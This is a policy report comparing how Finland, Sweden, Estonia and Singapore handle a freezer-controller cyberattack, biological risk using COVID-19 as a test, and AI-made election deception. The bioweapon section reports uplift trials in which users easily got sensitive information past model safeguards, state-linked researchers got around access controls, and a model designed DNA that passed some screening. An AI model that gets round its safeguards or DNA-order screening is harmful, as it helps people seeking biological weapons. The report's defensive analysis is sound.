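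The authorities mostly asked owners to act, because their strongest powers don't cover shop freezers. Singapore can order owners to disconnect a machine, but that power is aimed at systems behind essential services, and food retail isn't among the 11 sectors it covers. In the Estonian doctrine, a single shop would probably belong in one of the tiers below the Minimum Viable State, where the government does much less. That is sensible for one shop, but less so when 700 are attacked on the same night. This looks like a good case for a narrow legal power to have telecoms companies block outside access to a device of a type known to be vulnerable until its owner responds. Wrongly blocking a controller would cost its owner a technician's visit, which is much less than Lithuanians lost when their registers closed for five days.

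There was more than three weeks' warning. Danfoss had described the earlier attacks a year before. CERT-FR has since learned that Shahid Kaveh was searching for industrial equipment in France in April 2026. Euronews' *Hackers probed Europe’s fridge systems weeks before cyberattacks* (2026) describes basic weaknesses in connected refrigeration, and hospitals and data centres may have similar ones. Few people would have ranked supermarket freezers among the top national risks before October, so routinely searching for exposed equipment would have helped more than trying to predict the target.

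### Why the store counts can't rank countries

The victim counts in the table reveal little about any country's defences without the number of controllers exposed and the number the attackers tried. Estonia had the fewest victims and Belgium the most, but the attackers may have had a longer list of Belgian addresses, or Belgian shops may have bought more of the vulnerable models. Suppose one country has 2,000 exposed controllers and loses 50, while another has 40 and loses 10. The first has five times as many victims, but it lost only 2.5 percent of its exposed controllers, compared with 25 percent in the second.

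Reporting also differs between countries, and a country that looks harder for attacks will find more of them. ICA, a large Swedish chain, declined to say how many of its stores were affected, so Sweden's total is unknown. SuperValu's 13 Irish stores cleared their shelves as a precaution, and some of that food may still have been cold. The Finnish police count only the cases reported to them, and a shopkeeper who blames the failure on an old freezer won't call the police.

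Better measures would be the share of exposed controllers that owners closed off between 12 October and 1 November, and the time from the first alarm until a freezer returned to its normal temperature. The French figure of 71 percent is the closest to the first measure, and the figure of a few minutes at one Estonian shop is the closest to the second. Neither measure is available for enough countries to make a comparison.

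### The Nordic-Baltic Cyber Consortium

On 30 November, the cybersecurity authorities of eight Nordic and Baltic countries met in Copenhagen to discuss how to warn each other more effectively. Denmark coordinates their cooperation, the Nordic-Baltic Cyber Consortium, and the EU helps fund it. They already exchange information, and according to Teige they plan a shared system, not yet built, in which national specialists could compare what they see and identify threats.

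A shared system would probably help most with clues that mean little in one country. If Estonia, Latvia and Norway each notice a few attempts to log in to refrigeration controllers, none may think it worth a warning, but together they could see a pattern. The system could also help during a single night of attacks, when a technician's report from the first affected country might give its neighbours an hour to disconnect similar equipment, if someone able to do it was on duty.

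Faster sharing would have helped less between the two waves. Finland was contacting owners a day after the French authorities learned of the attack, even though France isn't a Nordic or Baltic country. The delays came after the warning. A shared list of who owns and services exposed equipment, which telecoms companies and installers could help to compile, might save more freezers than a quicker alert. The list would also be very useful to an attacker, so the eight countries would have to guard it well.

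## COVID-19 as a test of preparedness for a biological attack

An infectious disease keeps spreading until people stop passing it on. Finland, Sweden, Estonia and Singapore have never faced a large deliberate release of a pathogen, and COVID-19 is the closest they have come to one. The pandemic tested their masks, contact tracing and hospitals, but not the measures meant to stop someone from making a biological weapon, which become more important if AI can help people make one.

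### Does AI help people make biological weapons?

A model that answers hard questions about viruses may add little if anyone can find the same answers online. Researchers therefore measure uplift, which is how much better people do with AI than without it. The result depends heavily on who takes part and what the comparison group can use. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with novices in a real laboratory, while *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes novices solving problems on a computer. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with trained biologists. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a trial comparing the company's new Beam model with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model.

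| Trial | Participants and task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, eight weeks of laboratory work | Internet only | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, computer-based problems | Internet only | AI users were 4.16 times as accurate |
| Anthropic | 28 PhD-level biologists, writing a plan | Internet only; an older model | Better plans with the new model, none complete |
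| Reflection | A small group of novices, writing a plan | Another AI model | Not statistically significant |

The laboratory trial is the most reassuring of these. In the summer of 2025, the participants, mostly undergraduates, tried to teach themselves the main steps of producing a virus, using a harmless one as a stand-in. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher. Half could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core work, compared with five of the 76 without it.

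Only nine participants finished, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of finishing to a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

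One explanation for the weak effect is tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain from laboratory work and can't easily get from text. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) used the participants' chats and notebooks to identify a second explanation, the AI's own mistakes. For one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that a lack of practical skill was the main obstacle. But according to the notebooks, only 29 had used a plan that could work. Many of the others had failed at a step done entirely on a computer, where the AI often gave wrong advice. Models released in 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

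Twelve successes out of 29 is 41 percent, about twice the rate based on the original count. But the 29 may have been the more able participants, so better advice wouldn't necessarily raise everyone else's success rate to that level.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that a lack of laboratory experience is a weak defence because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. The trial gives this some support, since about one novice in 17 finished within eight weeks, with or without AI. However, the organisers provided the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without anyone noticing.

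AI makes a much larger difference to tasks done on a computer. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The models often did better alone than novices did using them, so people will probably get more out of them with practice. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

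SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reported that virologists averaged 22.1 percent on difficult questions in their own fields, and that OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of the virologists. Most public multiple-choice tests in biology have since become so easy that they no longer distinguish one model from another, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons*.

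Writing a complete plan is harder than answering questions. In Anthropic's trial, graders checked each plan for 18 errors, any one of which would have ruined the procedure. Biologists using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 of these errors, compared with 6.6 for those using an older model, and the best plan still contained two. Anthropic says even a perfect plan would be difficult for experts to carry out.

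Models have improved since that trial. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, treats the model as able to help people with basic technical training make a known weapon, though the company calls this a cautious assumption. Anthropic does not think the model can replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon. Expert testers found that the model made mistakes in scale and dose that only a knowledgeable user would catch. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges Anthropic to test with more people and commission independent assessments.

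Reflection's choice of comparison group is another problem. If Kimi K3 already helps a novice a great deal, Beam could be dangerous without helping any more than Kimi K3 does. A series of developers could each truthfully report no added risk over the previous model, especially if each increase were too small for a trial to detect.

There is little public evidence of what would-be attackers have done. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted five possible cases of biological misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. In two, researchers wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses. Anthropic took the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers routinely get around its access controls, not that an AI-assisted attack was imminent. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026),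 the users used its less capable models, not the Mythos or Fable class.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also finds that AI helps more with digital work than with laboratory work. A health ministry should probably assume that AI already helps people plan an attack. It should take little comfort from the laboratory trial, because the models tested are more than a year old.

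### Deaths in the four countries

Official COVID-19 death counts are a poor basis for comparing countries because governments tested and counted differently. Excess mortality avoids this problem by comparing deaths from all causes with the number expected in normal times. The table uses the deaths each country's statistics office registered, with 2019 as the baseline.

| Country | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | Three years together |
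|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | +3% | +7% | +17% | +9% |
| Sweden | +11% | +4% | +7% | +7% |
| Estonia | +3% | +21% | +12% | +12% |
| Singapore | +3% | +13% | +25% | +14% |

The death counts are reliable, but the choice of a normal year is debatable. Sweden had unusually few deaths in 2019. Using its 2015 to 2019 average as the baseline instead reduces the rise in 2020 from 11 to 8 percent, and the three-year rise from 7 to 4 percent. Singapore's population is ageing quickly, and its deaths were already increasing by about 2 percent a year before the pandemic. Assuming that trend would have continued without the pandemic, the three-year excess is about 9 percent instead of 14. Singapore also has fewer deaths per resident than Finland in a normal year, so the same percentage rise means fewer extra deaths per resident.

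Even after these corrections, Sweden did worst of the four in 2020 but had the smallest rise in deaths over the three years from 2020 to 2022. Critics and defenders of Swedish policy can therefore each support their case by choosing when to stop counting.

The first year of the pandemic is the better guide to a biological attack. Finland and Singapore had most of their infections after vaccines had arrived and the virus had become less deadly to the average patient. Delaying infections would be worth much more if the agent stayed as deadly as it started or had no vaccine.

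### Finland's masks and Sweden's missing ones

In March 2020, while many countries were competing for deliveries from China, Finland opened its emergency stockpile and sent masks and other protective equipment to hospitals. But the National Emergency Supply Agency handled emergency purchasing badly. It agreed to pay two Finnish businesspeople about €10 million for masks, and when the first planeload arrived in April, tests found that the masks were not good enough for hospital use. The head of the agency resigned within days.

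That plane carried about two million surgical masks at a time when Finnish health and care services were using roughly 500,000 a day, so even good masks would have lasted only four days. A stockpile has to last until reliable new supplies arrive, so having both contracts with manufacturers and someone who can check a certificate is nearly as important as the stockpile itself.

Sweden ranked seventh in the world in the 2019 Global Health Security Index, but it entered the pandemic without its Cold War medical stocks, and the municipalities that run its care homes had little protective equipment. The government's Corona Commission reported in December 2020 that the country had failed to protect elderly people. Nearly half of those who died in the first wave lived in care homes. The commission blamed the spread of the virus and long-standing weaknesses, including too few nurses, many temporary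 workers, and responsibility divided between regions and municipalities.

The commission later described Sweden's early response as slow and its preparedness as inadequate. In its final report, in February 2022, it accepted the decision to rely mainly on advice and voluntary action, but concluded that the government should have taken stronger measures in February and March 2020 and shown clearer leadership.

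Singapore had been preparing for a new respiratory disease since the SARS outbreak of 2003, which killed 33 people there. It had a national stockpile of masks and had opened a 330-bed infectious disease centre in 2019. When the first patient arrived in January 2020, health officials and police traced contacts and ordered them into quarantine. The government soon added a phone app, TraceTogether, which recorded who had been near whom.

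This system worked well for people in ordinary homes but badly for migrant workers. About 320,000 of them lived in dormitories, many sharing a bedroom and a bathroom with a dozen or more others. Charities warned of the danger in March, and by April the virus was spreading faster than anyone could trace it. Officials confined the workers to their dormitories, some for months. Blood tests showed that 47 percent of residents had been infected by December 2020, yet only two had died of the disease, mainly because most were young men. An agent that killed healthy young adults would have been catastrophic in the same buildings. New dormitories hold at most 12 people to a room.

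The government also lost some trust over TraceTogether. Officials had promised that its data would be used only for contact tracing, but in January 2021 a minister disclosed that the police could use it in criminal investigations. Parliament then limited police use to serious crimes. After a deliberate release, detectives would want this kind of data, so a government should decide who may use it before asking citizens to install a contact-tracing app.

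Estonia's first large outbreak followed volleyball matches against a team from Milan, held on the island of Saaremaa in early March 2020. The government restricted travel to the island, and the armed forces set up a field hospital beside the local one. Estonia had few deaths that spring, but in March 2021 its infection rate was among the highest in the world. Its digital services helped people get prescriptions and lessons at home but did not overcome reluctance to be vaccinated. Fewer than two-thirds of the population received the basic course, compared with about nine in ten people in Singapore. The state was also short of protective equipment at first, and in 2021 it expanded the remit of its oil-stockpiling agency to include medical supplies and food.

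### How much of this was preparation?

Norway's experience makes it hard to attribute Finland's low death toll in 2020 to the Finnish stockpile. A Norwegian commission found that the government had been badly prepared and had too little protective equipment, yet Norway registered slightly fewer deaths in 2020 than in 2019. Both countries had few infections at the start and restricted daily life early. The stockpile probably prevented infections among Finnish nurses and doctors, but the decisions Finland made in a single week of March seem to have mattered more for the country as a whole.

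Some places benefited from lucky timing. Stockholm's schools had their winter break in the last week of February, when the virus was spreading through Alpine ski resorts, and many families brought it home. Other parts of Sweden had taken their break earlier. The week's difference in school calendars had nothing to do with resilience, although a government can reduce the damage by testing returning skiers.

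Age and geography also affect the totals. In 2020 about 22 percent of Finland's population was 65 or older, compared with 15 percent of Singapore's citizens and permanent residents. Singapore is far more crowded, but nearly everyone entered through one airport and two land crossings, where it could control arrivals. Finland's towns are far apart, and many of its people live alone. The 2022 figures are harder to interpret because they also reflect heatwaves, influenza and delayed treatment for other illnesses.

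A reasonable reading is that preparation determined how well hospitals and care homes could protect people once the virus was inside, while early restrictions and luck largely determined how much virus reached them. Estonia's record also depends on vaccination, which requires public trust as much as planning.

### From a DNA order to a hospital bed

A country has several chances to stop a biological attack or limit its harm. The four countries are strong in different places.

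| Defence | Finland | Sweden | Estonia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of materials | Proposed EU screening law | Proposed EU screening law | Proposed EU screening law | Law on dangerous agents and toxins |
| Wastewater testing for COVID-19, from 2020 | National health institute | Universities | University of Tartu | Environment agency |
| Protective equipment | Long-standing national stockpile | Stocks being rebuilt | State stockpiling agency since 2021 | National stockpile since before COVID-19 |
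| Vaccines and drugs | EU purchases; hosts an EU emergency reserve | EU purchases | EU purchases | Own purchases |
| Intensive-care beds per 100,000 people before the pandemic | About 6 | About 6 | About 15 | About 11 |

The first measure is synthesis screening, in which a company that makes DNA to order compares the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Many large companies do this voluntarily, but screening costs money and turns customers away, so a careless competitor can charge less.

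The EU wants to make screening compulsory. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the Commission proposed its European Biotech Act on 16 December 2025. Most of the act is meant to help European biotechnology companies compete, but the European Commission also lists safeguards against misuse among its aims. *EU Biotech Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, describes screening and reporting duties that would cover certain high-risk products and benchtop synthesis machines, which let a laboratory make DNA itself. An advisory group would watch for new risks, including those from AI. The Commission was still sending the Council supporting documents in June 2026, including the staff paper *European Biotech Act* (2026). As a proposal, the act doesn't oblige companies in the EU to screen anything.

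Singapore's Biological Agents and Toxins Act, in force since 2006, controls who may hold, import or transfer listed pathogens and toxins, and requires approved facilities for the most dangerous ones. This gives officials strong powers over known laboratories, but checking each DNA order is a different task, because it has to happen before anyone has a pathogen to register.

Screening DNA orders in one country also leaves gaps abroad. If one company refuses a customer, the customer may find a less careful company in a country without a screening law, and that company won't know about the refusal unless the first one shares it. Benchtop DNA synthesizers add another gap if their makers don't build in the same checks. Even perfect screening in the EU wouldn't keep out an infection that arrived by plane from elsewhere. There is good reason for common rules, because each country pays for its own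 screening but the whole world benefits. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) lists research on worldwide screening of commercial DNA orders as a priority.

AI may also weaken the screening of DNA orders. In Anthropic's September tests, Mythos 5.1 designed DNA that passed some screening criteria, but its designs met all the requirements, including those for a working product, for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic doubts that the test measures real danger well. The results still suggest that sellers shouldn't rely only on comparing sequences, because software can't as easily hide that a customer has no laboratory or employer.

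If prevention fails, the next task is to detect the outbreak. A doctor may report an unusual cluster of patients, but only once they are ill enough to seek help. Wastewater testing can detect infections earlier, including in people who never see a doctor, but it can only trace them to a district, not a person. Its main weakness is that most routine tests look only for pathogens chosen in advance. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample could reveal an unfamiliar pathogen, but it costs more and produces more false alarms to investigate.

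If infections double every three days, an alarm raised two weeks earlier comes when about one twenty-fifth as many people are infected. That can be few enough to trace every contact instead of closing every school. A revised EU directive requires members to monitor wastewater during a public health emergency, and they have until July 2027 to put it into national law. Monitoring that begins only after an emergency is declared can track an outbreak but can't provide the first warning.

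Masks and cleaner indoor air are valuable because they work before anyone has identified the pathogen. A close-fitting respirator filters out an unknown airborne virus as well as a known one. Ventilation and air filters protect people who forget their masks or take them off to eat in a dormitory. Singapore issued guidance on ventilation during the pandemic, but upgrading old buildings is expensive. Neither masks nor cleaner air would do much against a disease that spreads through food or by touch.

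Vaccines and drugs take longer. Britain approved the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published. That was extraordinarily fast, but countries still had to rely on masks, distancing and medical care for almost eleven months. Finland, Sweden and Estonia bought vaccines through the EU, which gave Estonia the bargaining power of a much larger customer. Singapore negotiated its own contracts and received its first doses that December. Finland hosts an EU reserve of equipment and medicines for chemical, biological and nuclear emergencies.

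AI could shorten the wait for a remedy. In an exercise described in Anthropic's *System Card*, small teams of biologists had 16 hours to plan a defence against a fictional crop disease using Mythos 5.1. Graders could not reliably tell the general microbiologists' plans from the plant specialists'. This is encouraging for small countries with few specialists in any one disease, although growing, testing and manufacturing a remedy would take much longer than planning one.

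Hospitals are the last defence, and beds are the easiest part of their capacity to count. Sweden roughly doubled its intensive-care capacity in the spring of 2020 by cancelling operations and moving staff from other wards. The army also helped build a field hospital in a Stockholm exhibition centre, but it never treated a patient. More beds would have helped little without more nurses, and the nurses who could run a ventilator were already working.

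### If someone released it on purpose

COVID-19 reached most countries through a limited number of travellers, and the first of them could be traced for a while. An attacker could start outbreaks in several places at once. If infections double every three days, ten equal outbreaks have as many cases on the first day as one outbreak has after ten days. The defenders would lose those ten days before they knew anything had happened. Fewer neighbours would be able to lend them nurses, and they would have less chance to learn from places hit earlier, as others could from Stockholm and Saaremaa in 2020.

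An engineered agent might also resist the drugs, vaccines or tests that a country had stocked. AI is already useful for designing organisms. According to Bettelheim and Owens, a Stanford team announced in August 2026 that it had used generative AI to design a synthetic virus. Resistance is not certain, because it is difficult to build without weakening a pathogen in other ways. But the possibility is a reason to spend less on large stocks of one remedy and more on respirators, clean air and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine. Finland's practice of storing general supplies fits this approach better than stockpiling medicine for the last disease.

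In a natural pandemic, a region that has brought infections down can cautiously reopen. After an attack, it might have to keep its defences up in case of a second release until the police find whoever was responsible, which can take years. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people in the United States, and the FBI did not close its investigation until 2010. Even then, scientists disputed how strong the laboratory evidence was. France named a culprit for the October freezer attack in four weeks, partly because the attackers had reused their computers. A virus may carry few such clues, and scientists still disagree about where the virus that causes COVID-19 came from.

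Treatment can't wait for the investigation's findings, but the two conflict from the first hour. Doctors want to test a patient's sample and clean the room, while investigators want to preserve both. Under the Finnish model, the hospital would remain responsible for the patient and the police for the criminal investigation. They would need to agree beforehand on who gets the first sample.

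## Elections since 2024: defending against AI-made deception

A hospital can count its patients, but after most elections nobody even tries to find out how many votes a fake video changed.

### Sweden before the vote

Sweden prepared early for its election of 13 September 2026. According to the Swedish Election Authority's *National elections network* (2026), a group of agencies has worked together since 2021, and the cyber centre, the telecoms regulator and the tax agency joined it in late 2025. In February the government briefed the party leaders on election interference. The Psychological Defence Agency, which counters foreign influence operations, did not consider Sweden a priority target for Russia and had seen much less activity over the previous year than in 2022 and 2023.

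Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (MPF, its Swedish abbreviation) had nevertheless found a network of about 1,200 fake accounts on X, partly run by AI, which it named Holiday. According to MPF's *Nätverket Holiday* (2026), a state bought the network from a company in East Asia. The agency does not name the state and has made no definitive technical attribution. The accounts were more than ten years old, which makes them look more genuine and raises their price. Some had earlier been used in campaigns aimed at the United States, China and Taiwan, under other names and in other languages.

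In spring 2025 the network's accounts argued both sides of Swedish disputes about immigration, the economy and the climate, and chatted about football to seem human. The network went quiet late that year and came back larger. Its accounts now posted around the clock, used sarcasm and replied directly to real people, some of whom answered.

The network produced more than 50,000 posts, comments and shares, or about 42 per account over more than a year. That is a low rate for automated accounts, though a few replies under a popular post can reach many readers. MPF did not measure whether the network's activity changed anyone's mind.

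Preparation partly explains the discovery. Staff at Sweden's central bank spotted the first accounts after MPF led an exercise to teach them what to look for. MPF traced the rest and, with the telecoms regulator, alerted X, which closed every account in summer 2026. By then the network had been posting about Sweden for over a year, with a break.

A second operation, Matryoshka, was cruder. On 18 August it published at least six videos made to look like reports from news organisations such as *Dagens Nyheter*, AFP and Euronews. The videos combined stock footage with text and ominous music, which hardly requires AI, according to Nazari and Smirnova's *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X*. Each post showed between 133,000 and 211,000 views, but the operation's own accounts probably generated a large share of them, and few real people seem to have engaged. The operation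 also sent its videos to a Danish fact-checking organisation, and a journalist who debunks an obscure video may bring it more viewers.

X first rejected the researchers' complaint but had removed the videos by 24 August, six days after they appeared. An earlier study of Twitter (now X) found that a typical post gets half its views within about 80 minutes, so the removal came too late to matter much. The smaller network Bluesky now usually deletes Matryoshka's posts before they gain an audience, so faster action is possible.

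Euronews' *Sweden's election buffeted by suspicious social media accounts* (2026) reports that researchers identified more than 8,500 suspicious X accounts before the vote, many of which followed Swedish political accounts. Fake followers can make a politician look popular, but they aren't evidence that anyone read or believed anything.

The day after the election, MPF and the National Cyber Security Centre said they had seen no major influence operation or cyberattack connected with the conduct of the vote, according to Digi.no's *Ingen store angrep mot valget i Sverige*.

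### Sweden after the vote

A week later, news broke that police were investigating possible vote buying in Borlänge, a town in central Sweden. An anonymous complaint and press reports alleged that people had driven voters to polling stations and given them money and pre-marked ballots to help a Left Party candidate, who won a seat with 648 personal votes. He denied the allegations. Reuters' *Swedish prosecutors probe election fraud allegation casting shadow over vote* (2026) reported that the case could lead to a new vote in the whole county, with 11 parliamentary seats at stake in a very close election.

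Claims of fraud in Sweden's election spread widely on social media. Ruderstam (2026), in *FOI*, reported that analysts at Sweden's defence research institute thought it very likely that actors linked to Russia were spreading the posts, though they couldn't tell who was behind all the accounts. By early October there were about 100,000 posts abroad. Sweden Herald's *Swedish election fraud claims spread abroad, driven by anti-immigration accounts* (2026) reports a Swedish government agency's finding that the traffic came mainly from large accounts with millions of followers. Those accounts didn't need bots to reach an audience.

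The police had received 125 reports of suspected fraud or other irregularities by 22 October, and 33 investigations were open in early November, according to *Utredning om valfusk i Solna nedlagd* (Sandén, 2026). Three people in Borlänge were formal suspects, but the candidate was not. The municipality found no sign of fraud at the polling station named in the allegations. Prosecutors dropped a case in Solna, near Stockholm, and by 30 November had also dropped parts of the Borlänge investigation, according to the blog post *Utredning om valfusk i Borlänge nedlagd* (Anders_S, 2026).

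The claims that did most to cast doubt on the election grew out of a real investigation, and came after the authorities had said the vote was sound. The agencies' statement of 14 September was still correct, since it covered the conduct of the vote. But a country that prepares for fabricated videos also has to prepare for a true story that others exaggerate. The Psychological Defence Agency's review of 2025, *Information influence targeting European elections in 2025*, had listed rumours of electoral fraud among Russia's standard methods.

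### Singapore, Finland and Estonia

Singapore's general election of May 2025 was the first under its ban on realistic fake content about candidates. In the best-known intervention of the campaign, officials had Meta block Facebook posts by two Malaysian politicians and a former Singaporean who had become an Australian citizen. Foreigners may not publish election advertising in Singapore, and the government accused the three of trying to sway voters along religious lines. The case did not involve deepfakes, as the posts were openly political and appeared under real people's accounts. The governing party's share of the vote rose from 61 to 66 percent, but no one can tell how the blocked posts would have affected the result.

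Finland and Estonia have had quieter elections. Finland elected a president in 2024 and held municipal and county elections in April 2025, while Estonia held local elections that October. There appears to be no public record of an AI-made operation on the scale of Holiday in either country. Estonia's most persistent election dispute is about internet voting. More than half of voters used it in the 2023 parliamentary election, and a domestic party, EKRE, contested the result without success. An agency like Sweden's couldn't counter that challenge, because it comes from citizens arguing about their own election.

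The EU's diplomatic service named Estonia and Sweden among the countries whose elections Russia might target next, according to a summary by the Social Science Research Council. Finland and Estonia both elect parliaments in spring 2027.

### Could anyone have detected an effect?

Researchers probably couldn't detect a campaign's effect on votes unless it was large. Suppose a campaign moved 1 percent of the people who saw it from one bloc to the other. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that shift, a researcher would need about 39,000 people who had seen the campaign and 39,000 similar people who hadn't. If it moved half a percent, each group would need about 157,000. An ordinary opinion poll asks one or two thousand people. The groups would also differ in other ways, since people who often argue about politics on X see more bots than people who don't.

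The most careful study of whether exposure affects votes examined an older operation, the posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency before the 2016 election. Eady and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users and checked which of them had seen the posts. One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and most of those users were already strongly partisan. The study found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in opinion or voting, although a sample of that size could have missed a small effect.

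Romania's 2024 presidential election shows that courts can be forced to rule on a result without knowing how many votes an online campaign moved. A little-known candidate won the first round after a surge on TikTok, and the constitutional court annulled the result, citing manipulation of voters and irregular campaign financing.

Even finding the attempts takes a lot of work. For *Økende, komplekst og uoversiktlig* (2026), Sivertsen, Lundberg and colleagues collected more than 22 million posts and comments from four platforms to find out whether foreign actors had tried to influence Norway's 2025 election. A government that only looks at accounts it already suspects will miss the operations it doesn't know about. If it reports finding no large operation, that is some evidence that there wasn't one, but almost no evidence about the effects of any attempts.

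### How persuasive is AI?

Experiments can measure persuasion directly because the researcher decides who talks to the AI. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) describes experiments in which nearly 77,000 British adults each chatted with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for about nine minutes on average. Conversations with GPT-4o shifted opinions about 40 percent more than a 200-word message written by the same model. The most persuasive set-up shifted opinions by almost 16 points on a 100-point scale.

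Including many factual claims made the arguments more persuasive, while tailoring them to the individual added very little. The most persuasive versions were also less accurate. In the conversations followed up a month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained.

Changing people's preferred candidate is harder than changing their view of a policy. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), 2,306 Americans talked to a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, where opinions of the candidates were less fixed, the shift was around 10 points. These effects are larger than the usual effect of television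 advertisements.

But the participants had agreed to talk, were paid, read the replies and stayed to the end, unlike a voter scrolling through X. Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to account for this difference in experiments with 10,417 people. Once people were paying attention, the AI was about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. Including the cost of getting that attention, they estimated that AI persuasion would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against about $100 for conventional campaigning, but concluded that conventional campaigns were still much easier to expand.

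The effect of persuasive conversations on an electorate depends heavily on how many voters have them. Suppose, hypothetically, that a conversation moves people by 10 points on an opinion scale, 40 percent of that shift lasts, and one voter in 50 has such a conversation. The average lasting shift across the electorate would be 0.08 points, and most people whose opinions move a little will vote as they would have anyway. Holiday's accounts wrote short replies rather than holding conversations, so the experiments are weak evidence of what those accounts achieved.

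The experiments apply better to chatbots that voters choose to consult, since nobody has to buy the attention of someone who asks an assistant which party has the better tax policy. In a country without a frontier lab, that assistant usually comes from a foreign company, and a slight slant in its answers would be harder to notice than 1,200 accounts with AI-made profile pictures. A small state could cheaply test for slant by regularly asking the most popular assistants the same political questions, which requires no access to the models' inner workings.

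### Can people spot a fake?

Diel and colleagues (2024) combined 56 studies in which about 86,000 participants tried to tell deepfakes from genuine material. On average, participants were right 55.5 percent of the time, which is not reliably better than guessing. Training and other aids raised accuracy to about 65 percent. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners judged an AI voice clone and a recording of the real person to be the same speaker about 80 percent of the time.

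These studies used fakes that are now old, and participants knew that some of the material was fake. A voter who isn't looking for fakes would probably be worse at spotting a new one. But a voter usually knows who posted a video and can check whether any newspaper has reported it, while participants in most laboratory tests can do neither.

This is a problem for advice that relies on visible flaws. MPF tells the public to watch for AI-looking profile pictures and signs of machine translation, but its report describes a network that began using sarcasm and more polished Swedish within a year. MPF's other suggestions, such as checking the source and getting news from several kinds of media, will stay useful longer because they don't depend on the fake being badly made.

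Gustafsson (2026), in *Experten*, also reported that AI made it harder to know who was behind an account during the fraud controversy. Ordinary users can do very little about this because they see only a profile picture and a few opinions. The platform can also see when an account changed its name and how many others changed theirs on the same day.

### What Finnish schools teach

Finland begins media education in early childhood. Its national school curriculum, which schools have followed since 2016, includes "multiliteracy", the ability to interpret and produce texts, images, sound and data. Teachers cover it across subjects. A maths teacher may show how a correct graph can mislead, an art teacher how cropping changes a photograph, and a history teacher how wartime propaganda worked. Libraries, newspapers, associations and the fact-checking organisation Faktabaari also provide lessons and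 materials, including for adults, who left school before this teaching began.

Finland regularly comes first in the Media Literacy Index from the Open Society Institute in Sofia, and this ranking is behind much of the international praise. The index is meant to estimate which societies are likely to resist false information, but it does not involve testing anyone on false news. In the 2023 edition, press freedom made up 40 percent of the score, education (mainly reading results and other school tests) 45 percent, trust in other people 10 percent and online participation in public affairs 5 percent. A country with good schools and a free press would rank high even if it taught no media education, so the index does not measure whether such lessons work.

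The OECD's Truth Quest survey of 2024 is better evidence because participants in 21 countries judged actual claims. Finns scored highest, getting 66 percent right against an average of 60 percent. The gap is real but modest, and could come from general schooling, trustworthy newspapers or the small number of people who write disinformation in Finnish.

A randomised trial can separate these explanations, and the best one took place in the Indian state of Bihar. Amar and colleagues (2025) worked with the state government on a trial of about 13,500 pupils in 583 villages, and offered some of them a four-month course on false health claims. Pupils who received the course became better at telling true claims from false ones, and were still better four months later. They also got better at judging political claims, which the course hadn't covered, and their parents improved too.

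That is good evidence that sustained teaching can work, though Bihar's pupils started with far less media education than Finland's. Finland could measure what its own teaching adds by introducing new lessons on AI in half of its municipalities a year before the rest and comparing pupils' test results between the two halves.

### Prebunking, labels, corrections and removal

Prebunking teaches people to recognise manipulation techniques, such as false choices or language designed to frighten, before they encounter them. It borrows the idea of vaccination by showing people harmless examples first. Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) bought advertising space on YouTube for 90-second prebunking videos. Within a day, viewers were about 5 percent better than other users at naming the technique in a test question. The gain is small, but such advertisements are cheap and can reach millions. However,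 recognising a technique in a test doesn't show that people would resist it at home, and the effect fades unless they get reminders.

A government can also prebunk with facts. Carey and colleagues (2025) told people in the United States and Brazil how election officials prevent fraud, before showing them anything false. This increased confidence in the elections and reduced belief in fraud. The facts themselves seemed to produce these effects, and warning people that false claims were coming did not help. Every four years, Sweden could explain what happens when someone reports fraud, who can order a new election and why most reports lead nowhere. People would find this easier to believe in May, well before the vote, than in the week after a scandal.

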